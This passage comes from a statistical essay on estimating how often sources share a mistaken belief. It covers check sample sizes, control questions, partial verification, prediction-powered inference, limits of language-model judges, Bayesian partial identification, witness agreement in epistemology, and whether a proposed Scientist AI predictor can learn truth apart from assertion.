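For an ε near 0.1 and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.03², or about 384 checks. A margin of 1 point takes about 3,460. These numbers are the same whether the sources have made ten thousand claims or ten billion, as long as the sample is random and small compared with the total.

If the analyst finds no errors, she can still set an upper limit on ε. If ε were 1 percent, 300 random checks would all come out clean with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So after 300 clean checks, she can be 95 percent confident that ε is below about 1 percent.

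An independent but fallible source provides less information per claim than a check. The analyst would need about 1,500 claims to estimate ε within 3 points by comparing Z with Y, whose accuracy she knows is 0.85, but only 384 if she checked the claims. Using Y may still be less work if it is an automatic instrument and each check takes an expert a day.

The error rate may differ between topics, so an average of 10 percent could mean 2 percent in half of the topics and 18 percent in the rest. Measuring the rate in each of twenty topics to within 3 points could take twenty times as many checks as measuring the average that precisely, or about 7,700. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses a similar problem in scoring language models' outputs. Its method accounts for a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate, and a stratified version lets them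 vary between kinds of output. But someone has to define the strata, and a sample that is representative overall may contain very few claims from a small topic with a high error rate.

Even a precise estimate of ε does not show which claims are wrong. Suppose the sources agree about a million claims and ε is 0.1. The 384 checks will expose about 38 of the 100,000 mistakes. For each unchecked claim, the analyst knows only that the shared belief has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. She can correct her confidence, but she has no reason to change any particular answer unless the checked errors have something in common that she can look for in the unchecked claims.

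### Control questions

Employers of online workers often mix in a few questions whose answers they already know. Each of these questions improves their estimate of a worker's reliability but takes the place of a question they want answered. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out the best balance for questions with numerical answers, such as the price of a household item.

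In their simplest model, a worker's estimate is the true value plus the worker's constant bias plus Gaussian noise with the same variance for everyone. The biases, like the judges' common error, cannot be identified from the reports alone.

Suppose each worker answers ℓ questions, of which k are controls, and r workers answer each of the other questions. One approach is to estimate each worker's bias from the controls, subtract it from the worker's other answers, and average the results. The mean squared error is then

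(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. More controls reduce the second factor but leave fewer answers for the target questions, which makes r smaller. The best k is about √ℓ. For workers who answer 100 questions each, the exact formula gives nine controls, and the 100 answers are then worth about as much as 82 from workers whose biases are already known.

The other approach is to estimate the biases and the true values jointly, using the answers to all the questions. If one worker's estimates are usually $3 above another's on the same items, their biases differ by about $3, whatever the items cost. The controls are then needed mainly to fix the overall level, which is a single number for the whole crowd. The best k is about ℓ/√n, where n is the number of target items. With 50 questions per worker and 400 target items, that means two controls per worker, compared with six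 under the first approach. This result assumes that the employer assigns questions at random, with the same number of workers for each item and the same number of items for each worker. It also assumes that there are as many workers as target items, and that both numbers are large.

Liu and colleagues tested the simple model on 155 students' estimates of the prices of 80 products. All the students tended to guess too low. A larger crowd would have repeated this shared error, but a few controls could largely correct it because they treated each student's bias as the same for every product on a logarithmic scale. Mistaken beliefs about scattered facts are harder to correct. If the sources are wrong about a tenth of all historical dates, an analyst who finds one wrong date can't use it to correct the others.

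The joint method also depends more on having the right model. Liu and colleagues simulated workers who had biases, then analysed their answers with a model that allowed only for differences in noise. The joint method did worse than the two-step one and needed nearly half of the questions to be controls. On the real prices, both methods did best with more controls than the theory predicted, although using the predicted number was only slightly less accurate. The theory's predictions were closer to the best number of controls for 386 people's forecasts of American football scores, where the researchers used professional bookmakers' point spreads as the true values.

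### Verifying some of the patients

In medicine, the equivalent of a control question is a definitive test that is too expensive or invasive to give everyone. Different models of how tests depend on each other can fit the data equally well, so Albert and Dodd (2008) combined definitive results for some patients with ordinary test results for all of them. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, verifying even a small percentage of patients made the estimated error rates depend little on which model of dependence was assumed.

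A definitive test helps because it directly reveals something the rival models disagree about. Among 100 women with confirmed infections, one model fitted to the earlier chlamydia data predicts about 78 positive GenProbe results and the other predicts about 89, a difference large enough to show up in most samples of that size.

However, if 3 percent of women are infected, finding 100 infected women in a random sample would take about 3,300 definitive tests. Giving the definitive test only to women with at least one positive result would be cheaper, but it would miss any infected women among the 4,328 who tested negative on all six tests. Those cases would show whether the six tests miss the same infections.

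Albert and Dodd's simulations assumed six tests with the same sensitivity and specificity. Koukounari and colleagues ran simulations based on schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, in which the tests differed and the prevalence varied. They found that the models fitted poorly when the disease was rare, and concluded that definitive results for some patients were then needed to reduce the bias in the estimated error rates.

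They also describe a study of 89 people in Zambia in which a different kind of evidence greatly changed the number identified as infected. The standard method, which looks for the parasite's eggs in stool, identified 45 people as infected, and a second test identified 55, including six false positives. A search for the parasite's DNA in urine found it in 79. Koukounari and colleagues expect the DNA test to become the accepted standard, though there is currently no agreed standard.

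#### Who gets checked

The sample sizes above assume that cases are checked at random, but doctors usually have a reason for ordering a definitive reference test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that estimates of a test's accuracy may be biased when only some patients receive the reference test.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test detects 80 percent of the ill and clears 90 percent of the healthy. It gives 170 positive results, of which 80 are correct, and 830 negative results, of which 20 are wrong. Doctors verify every positive result but only a random tenth of the negative ones, so they find two of the 20 missed cases. Among the verified patients, the test appears to detect 80 of 82 ill people, or 98 percent, and to clear only 47 percent of the healthy.

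The analyst can easily correct this bias by counting each verified patient who tested negative ten times, which recovers the original numbers. This works because the doctors chose at random among patients with the same test result. It would fail if they had also picked out those who looked unwell, unless the analyst had a record of what they noticed and could adjust for it.

When some claims cannot be checked at all, no weighting of the checked ones is guaranteed to give the right ε. If 60 percent of claims are checkable and the shared belief is wrong about a tenth of those, the checkable claims contribute 0.06 to ε. The other 40 percent could contribute anything from 0 to 0.40, so ε lies between 0.06 and 0.46. Checking every checkable claim would not narrow this range. To get a single number, the analyst has to assume some relationship between the two kinds of claim, for example that they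 have the same error rate. That assumption seems optimistic when people correct mistakes mainly because somebody could check them.

### Combining a few checks with many cheap judgments

Sometimes the analyst wants an average, such as the proportion of claims that are true, and can use a small random sample of checks to correct a much larger body of unreliable judgments. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. To estimate the average of an outcome Y, which is here the truth itself, from a predictor f, they compute

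(average prediction for N unchecked cases) − (average of f − Y for n checked cases).

The second term estimates the predictor's bias. Subtracting it makes the estimate unbiased, however poor the predictions are. The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N).

When N is very large, the second term under the root is negligible, so the width depends mainly on the number of checked cases and how much the prediction errors vary.

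Suppose the sources collectively believe 30 percent of a million claims. An analyst checks 400 of the claims at random and finds that the sources wrongly accept 8 percent of them and wrongly reject 2 percent. She subtracts the 6-point difference and estimates that 24 percent of all the claims are true, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. The 400 checks alone would have given a margin of 4.2 points, so using the sources' beliefs about the other claims improves the estimate as much as about 360 extra checks would.

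The guarantee requires that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same distribution and that the predictor is independent of both sets of data, for example because its developers trained it on other data. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the distributions differ. They tested the method on fully labelled data by hiding most of the labels. The table shows how many labelled examples they needed to reach a statistically significant conclusion.

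| Question | Labels plus predictions | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Are modified sites on proteins more common in disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Is the median expression level of a yeast gene above five? | 764 | 900 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance analysis | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income analysis | 177 | 282 |

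Using the predictions reduced the number of labels needed by between 15 and 60 percent. Treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the correct answer in every application.

Poor predictions can make the original method less precise than using the labels alone, because the prediction errors vary more than the outcome does. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions, which can be zero.

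#### The limit on what a judge can save

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and hope that a few human labels will be enough to correct the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the saving in human labels is small when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

They consider a model whose answers are each either right or wrong, and a judge that marks each answer right or wrong. The evaluator wants to know the model's true score b, which is the share of its answers that are right. She has n randomly chosen answers with both a true label and the judge's verdict, and any number of others with only the verdict. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, no unbiased estimator can make the n labels worth more than

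n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit as the number of unlabelled answers grows.

The main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the evaluator needs at least half as many labels to reach a given precision as she would without it.

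Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time, and the judge correctly marks 80 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. The judge then rejects right answers and wrong answers equally often, each making up 16 percent of all answers, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.26, and 1,000 labels with unlimited verdicts are about as useful as 1,360 labels alone.

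The factor-of-two limit does not apply to judges that are much better than the model. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by at most eight. Dorner and colleagues add that the gain can be larger on tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing one. They also extend the factor-of-two limit to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but they prove this only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased estimator.

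In these tests, the largest possible gain from yes/no verdicts was below a factor of two, and often well below, except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Using probabilities instead raised this maximum a little, to just over two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a smaller model from the same family.

An evaluator could save more labels by assuming that the judge is equally biased towards every model, but that assumption can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 percent of a set of yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets all of those right plus another 5 percent of the set, and model B gets everything that A does plus a further 5 percent, so their true scores are 85 and 90 percent. If the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the key, A scores 95 percent and B scores 90, because A shares three-quarters of the judge's mistakes and B shares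 only half. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when every evaluated model correctly answers every question that the judge does.

A judge can agree with the true labels most of the time and still rank models incorrectly. If it agrees 85 percent of the time, it can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so without further assumptions its ranking is reliable only for models that are more than 30 points apart. To rank models that differ by two points, the judge would need to agree with the true labels more than 99 percent of the time for each of them.

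### Anchors that share the error

These calculations assume that the anchor is sound. A fact-checker who looks up disputed dates in an encyclopaedia based on the mistaken chronicle will confirm the chronicle's errors. If she repeats half of them, an ε of 0.10 will appear to be 0.05. If she repeats them all, ε will appear to be below 1 percent after 300 checks that find no errors. More checks of the same kind will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

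Partial dependence also distorts the calculation with channels. Suppose Y takes a fifth of its answers from the shared belief and judges the rest independently, as before. Its accuracy rises slightly, to 0.86, but its correlation with Z rises from 0.56 to 0.65. An analyst who knows that Y's accuracy is 0.86 will estimate ε at 0.05, half its true value. If she uses W instead of Y's known accuracy, her estimate will be 0.08. With a fourth, independent channel, she could tell that something was wrong, because the four channels would fail the test described earlier for four sources.

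Sunkavalli asks whether an analyst can measure how far the anchors share the judges' bias, instead of assuming that they don't. To the earlier model of a judge's score (true quality t plus common bias c plus independent noise), he adds anchors, which are sets of reference scores such as ratings by human experts. Anchor k's score is t + λ_k c plus independent noise, so λ_k is 0 for a clean anchor and 1 for one that contains the judges' bias in full. Assuming that quality and bias are uncorrelated, the covariances between scores are

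K = Var(t) + Var(c) for two judges,

M_k = Var(t) + λ_k Var(c) for a judge and anchor k,

P = Var(t) + λ_1 λ_2 Var(c) for the two anchors.

Two judges and two anchors thus give four equations (K, M_1, M_2 and P) for four unknowns. The solution is

Var(t) = (K · P − M_1 · M_2) / (K + P − M_1 − M_2),

and the other unknowns follow from it. Neither anchor has to be clean.

In the earlier example, two judges' scores have a covariance of 10. If true quality and shared bias each contribute 5, λ_1 is 0.2 and λ_2 is 0.6, then M_1 is 6, M_2 is 8 and P is 5.6. The formula gives (56 − 48)/(15.6 − 14) = 5, the correct variance of quality. An analyst who trusted the first anchor completely would take M_1 as that variance and get 6.

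The denominator equals (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) Var(c), so the formula is undefined if either anchor contains all of the judges' bias, and unreliable if either contains nearly all of it.

The formula worked well in simulations that followed the model. Sunkavalli measured contamination as the correlation between an anchor's error and the judges' common bias. With 40,000 items, the average estimates were 0.299 and 0.701 for true correlations of 0.3 and 0.7. With 500 items, the 95 percent interval for an anchor with a correlation of 0.7 was about 0.24 wide. He also tried a method that assumes one anchor is clean and uses it to test a second. The second anchor's true correlation was 0.5, but the method's estimate fell from 0.50 to zero as the first anchor's correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, so a badly contaminated anchor appeared clean. The new formula's estimate stayed at 0.50.

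The formula cannot detect a bias that affects all the judges and anchors equally. Adding such a bias, with a variance of 2, to the scores in the example raises K, M_1, M_2 and P by 2 each, and the formula then gives 7 for the variance of quality instead of 5. The estimates of anchor contamination do not change, so they do not reveal the error. The argument in the non-identifiability proof applies here because the anchors are now among the sources that share the error.

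A second common bias that affects only the judges can also distort the results, and in one simulation it lowered the estimated correlation for a contaminated anchor from 0.70 to 0.57. If the bias comes from judges with the same developer or base model, the analyst can avoid it by calculating K only from pairs of judges in different families. If it comes from something common to the whole panel, such as a shared prompt, no statistic calculated from the panel alone can separate it from the first bias. Sunkavalli advises against using the method on panels whose judges share a prompt template.

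Judges often rate answers on a scale of 1 to 5, which shows the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between them. If all the judges and anchors use such scales, no number of anchors is enough in general to identify the anchor contamination. Sunkavalli gives an example in which the same correlations are compatible with a contamination of 0.30 or 0.80. With at least three anchors scored on a continuous scale, the contamination becomes identifiable again, but the estimates are much noisier.

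No real panel has yet met the formula's assumptions. If these held, the common bias and the true quality would affect every judge equally, and all pairs of judges should have the same covariance. Sunkavalli checks for this before applying the formula, and both real panels he tested failed. Unevenness in the covariances was 0.59 for three people who rated 431 stories, when chance would rarely produce more than 0.25. It was 0.18, against a threshold of 0.06, for six language models from different providers that scored 499 answers to mathematics and science questions.

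To see the effect of ignoring the test, he built three artificial anchors for the six models, with contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The formula gave 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The clean anchor therefore looked heavily contaminated, and the last estimate was impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. He then rescaled each model's scores according to how strongly they responded to the true quality, which he knew from the answer key. The estimates improved to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, although the panel still failed the test. An analyst without the key could not have made this correction, because it uses the quantity the method is meant to estimate.

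## Can prior beliefs replace the missing evidence?

An analyst without an anchor can still estimate the shared error rate ε if she starts from a prior, a probability distribution expressing what she believed before seeing any reports. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each parameter value by the probability of the reports given that value, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The result, the posterior distribution, exists whether or not the parameters are identifiable, so she gets an answer even when the reports contain no information about ε.

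### What the reports leave unchanged

Split the parameters into θ_I, which the reports identify, and θ_U, which they do not. The probability of the reports D depends only on θ_I, so

p(θ_I, θ_U | D) ∝ p(D | θ_I) · p(θ_I) · p(θ_U | θ_I),

and it follows that

p(θ_U | θ_I, D) = p(θ_U | θ_I).

The reports change the analyst's beliefs about θ_I. But for any given value of θ_I, they do not change her beliefs about θ_U, as *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) points out.

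In the shared-belief model with half the claims true, θ_I consists of the sources' fidelities and θ_U is ε. Suppose the analyst's prior for ε is Beta(1, 9), with density 9(1 − ε)⁸. Its mean is 0.1, and it gives a 13 percent probability that ε is above 0.2. If this prior does not depend on the fidelities, no number of reports will change it. When a very large number of sources all affirm a claim, the analyst can be practically certain that the shared belief affirms it too. The probability that the claim is true is then the mean of 1 − ε, which is 0.9, and reports on ten million more claims would not change it.

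Readers with other priors stay at other numbers. Checked claims, unlike reports, bring them together:

| Prior for ε | Probability that a unanimous claim is true, before and after unlimited reports | The same, after 400 random checks that find 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Beta(3, 7) | 0.70 | 0.90 |

According to Gustafson's *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, a non-Bayesian statistician with unlimited data learns the region of parameter values that fit. A Bayesian also gets a distribution over that region, which purports to show which values are more plausible. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) states that the data only locate the region, and the prior determines the distribution within it. Some statisticians therefore report the region alone, or the range of answers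 that a class of priors would give. For the three readers in the table, that range is 0.70 to 0.99.

Reports can still change beliefs about ε if the prior links ε to something they identify. Suppose the analyst thinks that every proportion of true claims is equally likely, and assumes that the shared belief is wrong equally often about true and false claims. She finds that the sources collectively believe only 5 percent of claims. This rules out any ε between 0.05 and 0.95, because any error rate in that range would make the sources believe more than 5 percent of claims, whatever proportion is true. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, her estimate of ε falls from 0.10 to about 0.024.

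Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show more generally how data can be informative about an unidentified parameter through the prior for the identified ones. The resulting inference is only as reliable as the assumption linking the parameters. For example, if the shared belief could be wrong more often about true claims than about false ones, the sources might reject nearly all claims even when 90 percent of them are true.

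### Observers who see the same data and still disagree

Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it if the signals are informative. We might therefore expect any two reasonable people to agree once they share enough evidence. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) examine what happens if people are also slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth.

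In their simplest case, two observers want to know whether the state of the world is A or B. They see the same endless sequence of signals, each of which is "a" or "b", and so learn the long-run share of "a" signals, ρ, exactly. In the standard model, both know how often "a" occurs in each state, and ρ tells them the state. Acemoglu and colleagues replace this knowledge with a condition they call full support: in each state, each observer's prior gives a positive density to every possible value of ρ. No long-run share is then impossible in either state, and an observer's final odds are

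odds of A = (prior odds of A) · g_A(ρ) / g_B(ρ),

where g_A and g_B are the densities that the observer gave to ρ in the two states before seeing any signals.

Suppose observer 1 starts with a probability of 1/3 for A and observer 2 with 2/3. Both are 99 percent confident that the signals are informative, with "a" pointing to A and "b" to B. Observer 1 expects between 74 and 76 percent of the signals to be right, and observer 2 expects between 77 and 79 percent. Each also allows a 1 percent chance that the signals are uninformative, in which case ρ could be anything. A share inside an observer's expected range then multiplies the odds by about 5,000, while a share outside it leaves them unchanged.

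| Long-run share of "a" | Observer 1's final probability of A | Observer 2's final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.9996 | 0.67 |
| 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.9999 |

Before the signals arrive, each observer is 99 percent sure of learning the state and even more sure that the other will not. Afterwards, they agree about how often "a" will occur and disagree only about what it means.

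Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such disagreement is possible close to every standard model. However small the uncertainty about the signals, it can take a form in which each observer is almost certain that they will learn the state and that the observers' beliefs will stay apart. With other forms, the disagreement vanishes along with the uncertainty. In one family of examples, this happens if the observers' densities fall off as fast as a normal distribution, but not if they have the thicker tails of a Pareto distribution. The observers' beliefs may also be close for a long time before they diverge.

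Economists often assume that people have a common prior, reasoning that shared experience will have produced one. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that learning justifies this assumption less well than economists generally presume. They also defend the assumption of full support, which allows that a signal might point the opposite way from what everyone supposed. In their example, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers in it would impress her, but one with 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, a judge who hears a thousand witnesses tell an identical story might begin to suspect that someone had coached them.

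### Can agreement create trust from nothing?

Philosophers have debated the related question of whether agreement between witnesses can support a story when no single witness is credible. In 1946, C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report counts for little by itself, but the witnesses would be unlikely to agree on a false story when they could have told so many different ones, so their agreement makes the story very probable. Lewis thought agreement could do this only if each witness had some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". BonJour was defending coherentism, the view that our beliefs are justified by how well they fit together.

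Michael Huemer argued against BonJour with a short proof in 1997, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) extended the proof to witnesses who report different but related facts. Both proofs assume that the reports are independent of each other given that the claim is true, and also given that it is false. If hearing one witness leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, that witness must be equally likely to affirm it whether it is true or false. Each such report multiplies the odds by 1, so a hundred conditionally independent ones still leave the odds unchanged. These witnesses are the guessers of the Dawid–Skene model, whose votes have zero weight.

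Lewis and BonJour, however, thought that surprising agreement should change our opinion of the witnesses. To represent this, we have to treat the witnesses' reliability as uncertain. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model a source as either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose reports are unrelated to the truth. They assume that a source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true.

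*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives formulas for updating belief in a claim and trust in its source together. Suppose a listener thinks a source has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable source answers at random, affirming the claim half the time. If she initially gives the claim a 10 percent chance of being true, hearing the source affirm it raises her belief in the claim to 25 percent and lowers her trust in the source to 17 percent. If she initially gives it a 90 percent chance, her belief rises to 96 percent and her trust to 64 percent. So her prior belief in the claim determines whether the report raises or lowers her trust in the source. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither this model nor a later one by Olsson, which allows for systematic liars, solves the problem of establishing the reliability of testimony from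 testimony.

Agreement among several witnesses can be very strong evidence. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, works through a model by Olsson in which either all the witnesses are perfectly reliable or all of them name suspects at random. We can apply it to a case from *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* with ten equally likely suspects, one called Smith. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the witnesses are reliable. The last column of the table adds a possibility that the model leaves out, a 5 percent chance that all the witnesses are repeating a single rumour, which is equally likely to name any of the ten suspects.

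| Witnesses who all name Smith | Probability of guilt if unreliable witnesses always choose independently | Probability of guilt if they may share a rumour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 57% | 48% |
| 3 | 93% | 67% |
| 4 | 99% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

The middle column supports Lewis. One report leaves the probability that the witnesses are reliable at 10 percent, but a second, matching report raises it to 53 percent. The reports are no longer conditionally independent given Smith's guilt alone, because a correct report from one witness is evidence that the others are reliable too. They are independent only once we know both who is guilty and whether the witnesses are reliable. Olsson proved that BonJour's claim fails here too, because agreement raises the probability of guilt only if a single report also raises it. In this example, a single report raises it from 10 to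 19 percent.

Lewis also claimed that we need not know how credible the witnesses are, so long as they have some credibility. Olsson objects that the same agreement can lead to very different probabilities. If the witnesses have a 1 percent chance of being reliable instead of 10, two matching reports make Smith's guilt only 18 percent probable. More witnesses would eventually make up for this in the middle column, but not in the last, where the probability of guilt has a limit that depends on how likely reliable witnesses are compared with a shared rumour. A listener who thinks the rumour has a 20 percent chance will never put Smith's guilt above 40 percent.

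Poston defends BonJour on different grounds. In the model, a listener whose beliefs do not change at all after a single report must be certain that the witnesses are unreliable, and Bayes' rule can never undo certainty. Poston compares her to someone who takes it for granted that a coin is fair and then sees 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. A sensible person would give up that assumption, and Poston argues that striking agreement among witnesses can likewise justify giving up the certainty that they are unreliable. Since ordinary Bayesian updating cannot produce this change, he proposes that the listener return to her underlying standards of evidence and work out what they imply about everything she now knows.

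Another way to defend coherentism is to weaken the independence assumption. Lewis required only that one witness's telling a false story should not make another more likely to tell it. Huemer (2007), in *Weak Bayesian coherentism*, derived a condition under which two witnesses can together support a claim that neither supports alone. He explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that once the first witness has affirmed the claim, the second must be more likely to affirm it if it is true than if it is false.

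For example, suppose two witnesses each say yes half the time, whatever the truth, but always agree when the right answer is yes and always disagree when it is no. Either witness's answer is useless alone, but two yeses together prove that the answer is yes, and so do two noes. Huemer shows more generally that, under his condition, a claim also becomes more probable when two individually worthless witnesses both fail to affirm it.

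He avoids this by redefining a worthless witness as one whose report changes nothing when the other witness does not support it. But such a witness still has some credibility in the original sense. After the first witness speaks and before the second does, the probability of the claim is an average over whether the second will support the first. If support would raise the probability and lack of support would leave it unchanged, the average must already be higher than the probability before the first witness spoke.

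### Does the simplest explanation favour the facts?

A reader who cannot measure ε might prefer the simplest hypothesis. "People report the facts" looks simpler than "people report a shared belief that is sometimes wrong", because the second adds a variable and an error rate.

Bayesian calculations often penalise extra parameters, because a flexible model spreads its probability over more possible data sets and gives less to the one that occurs. There is no such penalty here, because ε makes no difference to which reports are likely, so any preference for simplicity has to come from the analyst. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* studies priors that divide their weight between a partially identified model and simpler, identified versions of it. Suppose the analyst gives a 60 percent probability to ε = 0 and otherwise uses the Beta(1, 9) prior. If she has the same prior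 for the sources' accuracies in the first case as for their fidelities in the second, both hypotheses predict the reports equally well, so the 60 percent never changes. A unanimous claim then has a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 both before and after she reads the reports.

One way to express such a preference is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. A hypothesis that is ten bits shorter then starts with odds of 1,024 to 1. The length depends on the language in which we write the hypothesis. Enough data will usually outweigh a fixed difference in length, but not when both hypotheses predict the same reports. A language with a short word for "what people believe" and a long definition of "fact" could therefore permanently reverse which hypothesis is more probable.

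A preference for simple explanations most clearly favours the view that reports are true when a simple law about the world accounts for many of them. For example, people on different continents have recorded eclipses at times that follow from a few facts about the orbits of the Earth and the Moon. If these records reflected only a shared belief, we would have to explain separately why the belief matches the orbits and what really happened in the sky.

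A preference for simpler explanations favours treating reports as a shared error when taking them literally would complicate everything else we believe. People everywhere see a larger Moon near the horizon than overhead. If the Moon really changed size, it would have to be large for one observer and small for another at the same moment, whereas an illusion requires only a quirk of human vision. This argument relies on the rest of astronomy being right, so it can expose a shared error only where that error conflicts with beliefs we have better reason to trust. The wrong birth date that the encyclopaedias took from the chronicle conflicts with no such belief, and it is no more complicated than the right one.

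If the goal is only to predict what people will say, the simplest account leaves out the truth, because the shared belief is enough to make the prediction.

Finally, a learner who adopts the single simplest hypothesis can reach a different conclusion from one who averages over many. Suppose the shared belief includes 100 claims, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being false. The most probable list of errors is the empty one, because adding any error to a list makes it less probable. A learner who adopts the empty list will treat all 100 claims as true, even though that list has a probability of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A learner who averages over all the lists will expect ten of the claims to be false, without knowing which.

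## Can an AI trained on text learn truth as something distinct from assertion?

A system that only predicts text can do so without representing the truth. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system designed to represent it. Their design, the Scientist AI that LawZero advocates, estimates the probability that statements about the world are true and is meant to have no goals of its own.

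### Two kinds of record

Before training, the design converts all its sources into records of two kinds. Factual observations are direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record of this statement is true whether or not the Earth accelerates this way, because it records only that the society made the claim. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

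The main component, the Predictor, learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short descriptions, and updates it on the records. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. Whenever someone asserts x, the Explainer must propose "x is true" (Requirement 4.6). The Predictor therefore has to give x itself a probability, even if nobody has observed whether x is true. For the Flat Earth record, the proposals would include "the Earth constantly accelerates upward" and perhaps "the society's members believe this", and the Predictor should give the first a low probability.

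The case for expecting these probabilities to be about the truth has four supports:

- **Informative data (Requirement 3.16).** As records accumulate, they must reveal as much about the world's causal structure as all observable facts together could.
- **Semantic anchoring (Remark 4.7).** "x is true" gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including measurements, deductions, paraphrases and translations as well as assertions.
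- **Dominant facts (Assumption 4.10).** With enough data, the most probable causal models typically give facts a central role in explaining what people say.
- **Adequate meaning (Assumption 4.11).** With enough data and computation, the Predictor does not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement.

Bengio and colleagues defend the third support by arguing that people's beliefs generally come from states of the world, that one fact can explain assertions in many contexts, and that facts constrain one another, whereas people can contradict each other freely. They do not claim to have proved the two assumptions, and say that developers must test them.

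### The right name and the wrong meaning

In the earlier example, three sources share a belief that is wrong about a tenth of all claims. Two causal models can explain their reports, and both include a variable called "x is true". In model A, as in the Dawid–Skene model, the truth of x directly causes each report. Model B is the shared-belief model.

Every pattern of reports has the same probability under model A as under model B. But when all three sources affirm x, the probability that x is true is 0.988 under model A and 0.891 under model B. If the prior gives the two models equal weight, the Predictor's answer is 0.94, however many reports it reads.

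In model A, the variable called "x is true" functions as the shared belief. We could describe this as giving "true" the wrong meaning or as overestimating the sources' reliability, but model A's answers are the same either way. Requirement 4.6 guarantees only that a variable with the right name exists, so it does not exclude model A. Assumption 4.10 does not exclude it either, since a fact has a central role in both models. A prior that favours short descriptions could make the problem worse. If model A's description is ten bits shorter than model B's, the Predictor's answer rises to 0.988.

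The requirement of informative data does not help when the only evidence is testimony. In symbols, it is

I(D_n; W) → I(O; W) as n grows,

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, D_n is the first n records, W is the causal model, and O is everything that someone could observe or deduce from observations. If people's reports are all that anyone can observe about a subject, O reveals nothing about the shared error rate ε. Records that reveal nothing about ε then meet the requirement.

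### What measurements and entailments add

Factual observations can separate the two models. Suppose 1,000 of the claims have measurements as well as reports. Model A predicts that all three sources will be wrong together on about 6 of them, and model B predicts about 56. The Predictor would soon settle on model B and lower its answer for unmeasured unanimous claims to 0.89. That figure would be right if the shared belief is wrong as often about unmeasured claims as about measured ones. The need for this assumption is the usual difficulty with anchors.

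Measurements also help to fix what "true" means. Bengio and colleagues point out that the same words name both the fact and the content of the assertion, so using one representation for both compresses the data best. A Predictor could instead read "x is true" literally for measured claims and as "people believe x" for all others. That rule takes more bits to describe and predicts the records no better, so here a preference for short descriptions does favour the intended meaning. But it fixes only the meaning. A Predictor can understand that a question is about the king's birth, not about the chronicle, and still have no way to find out when he was born.

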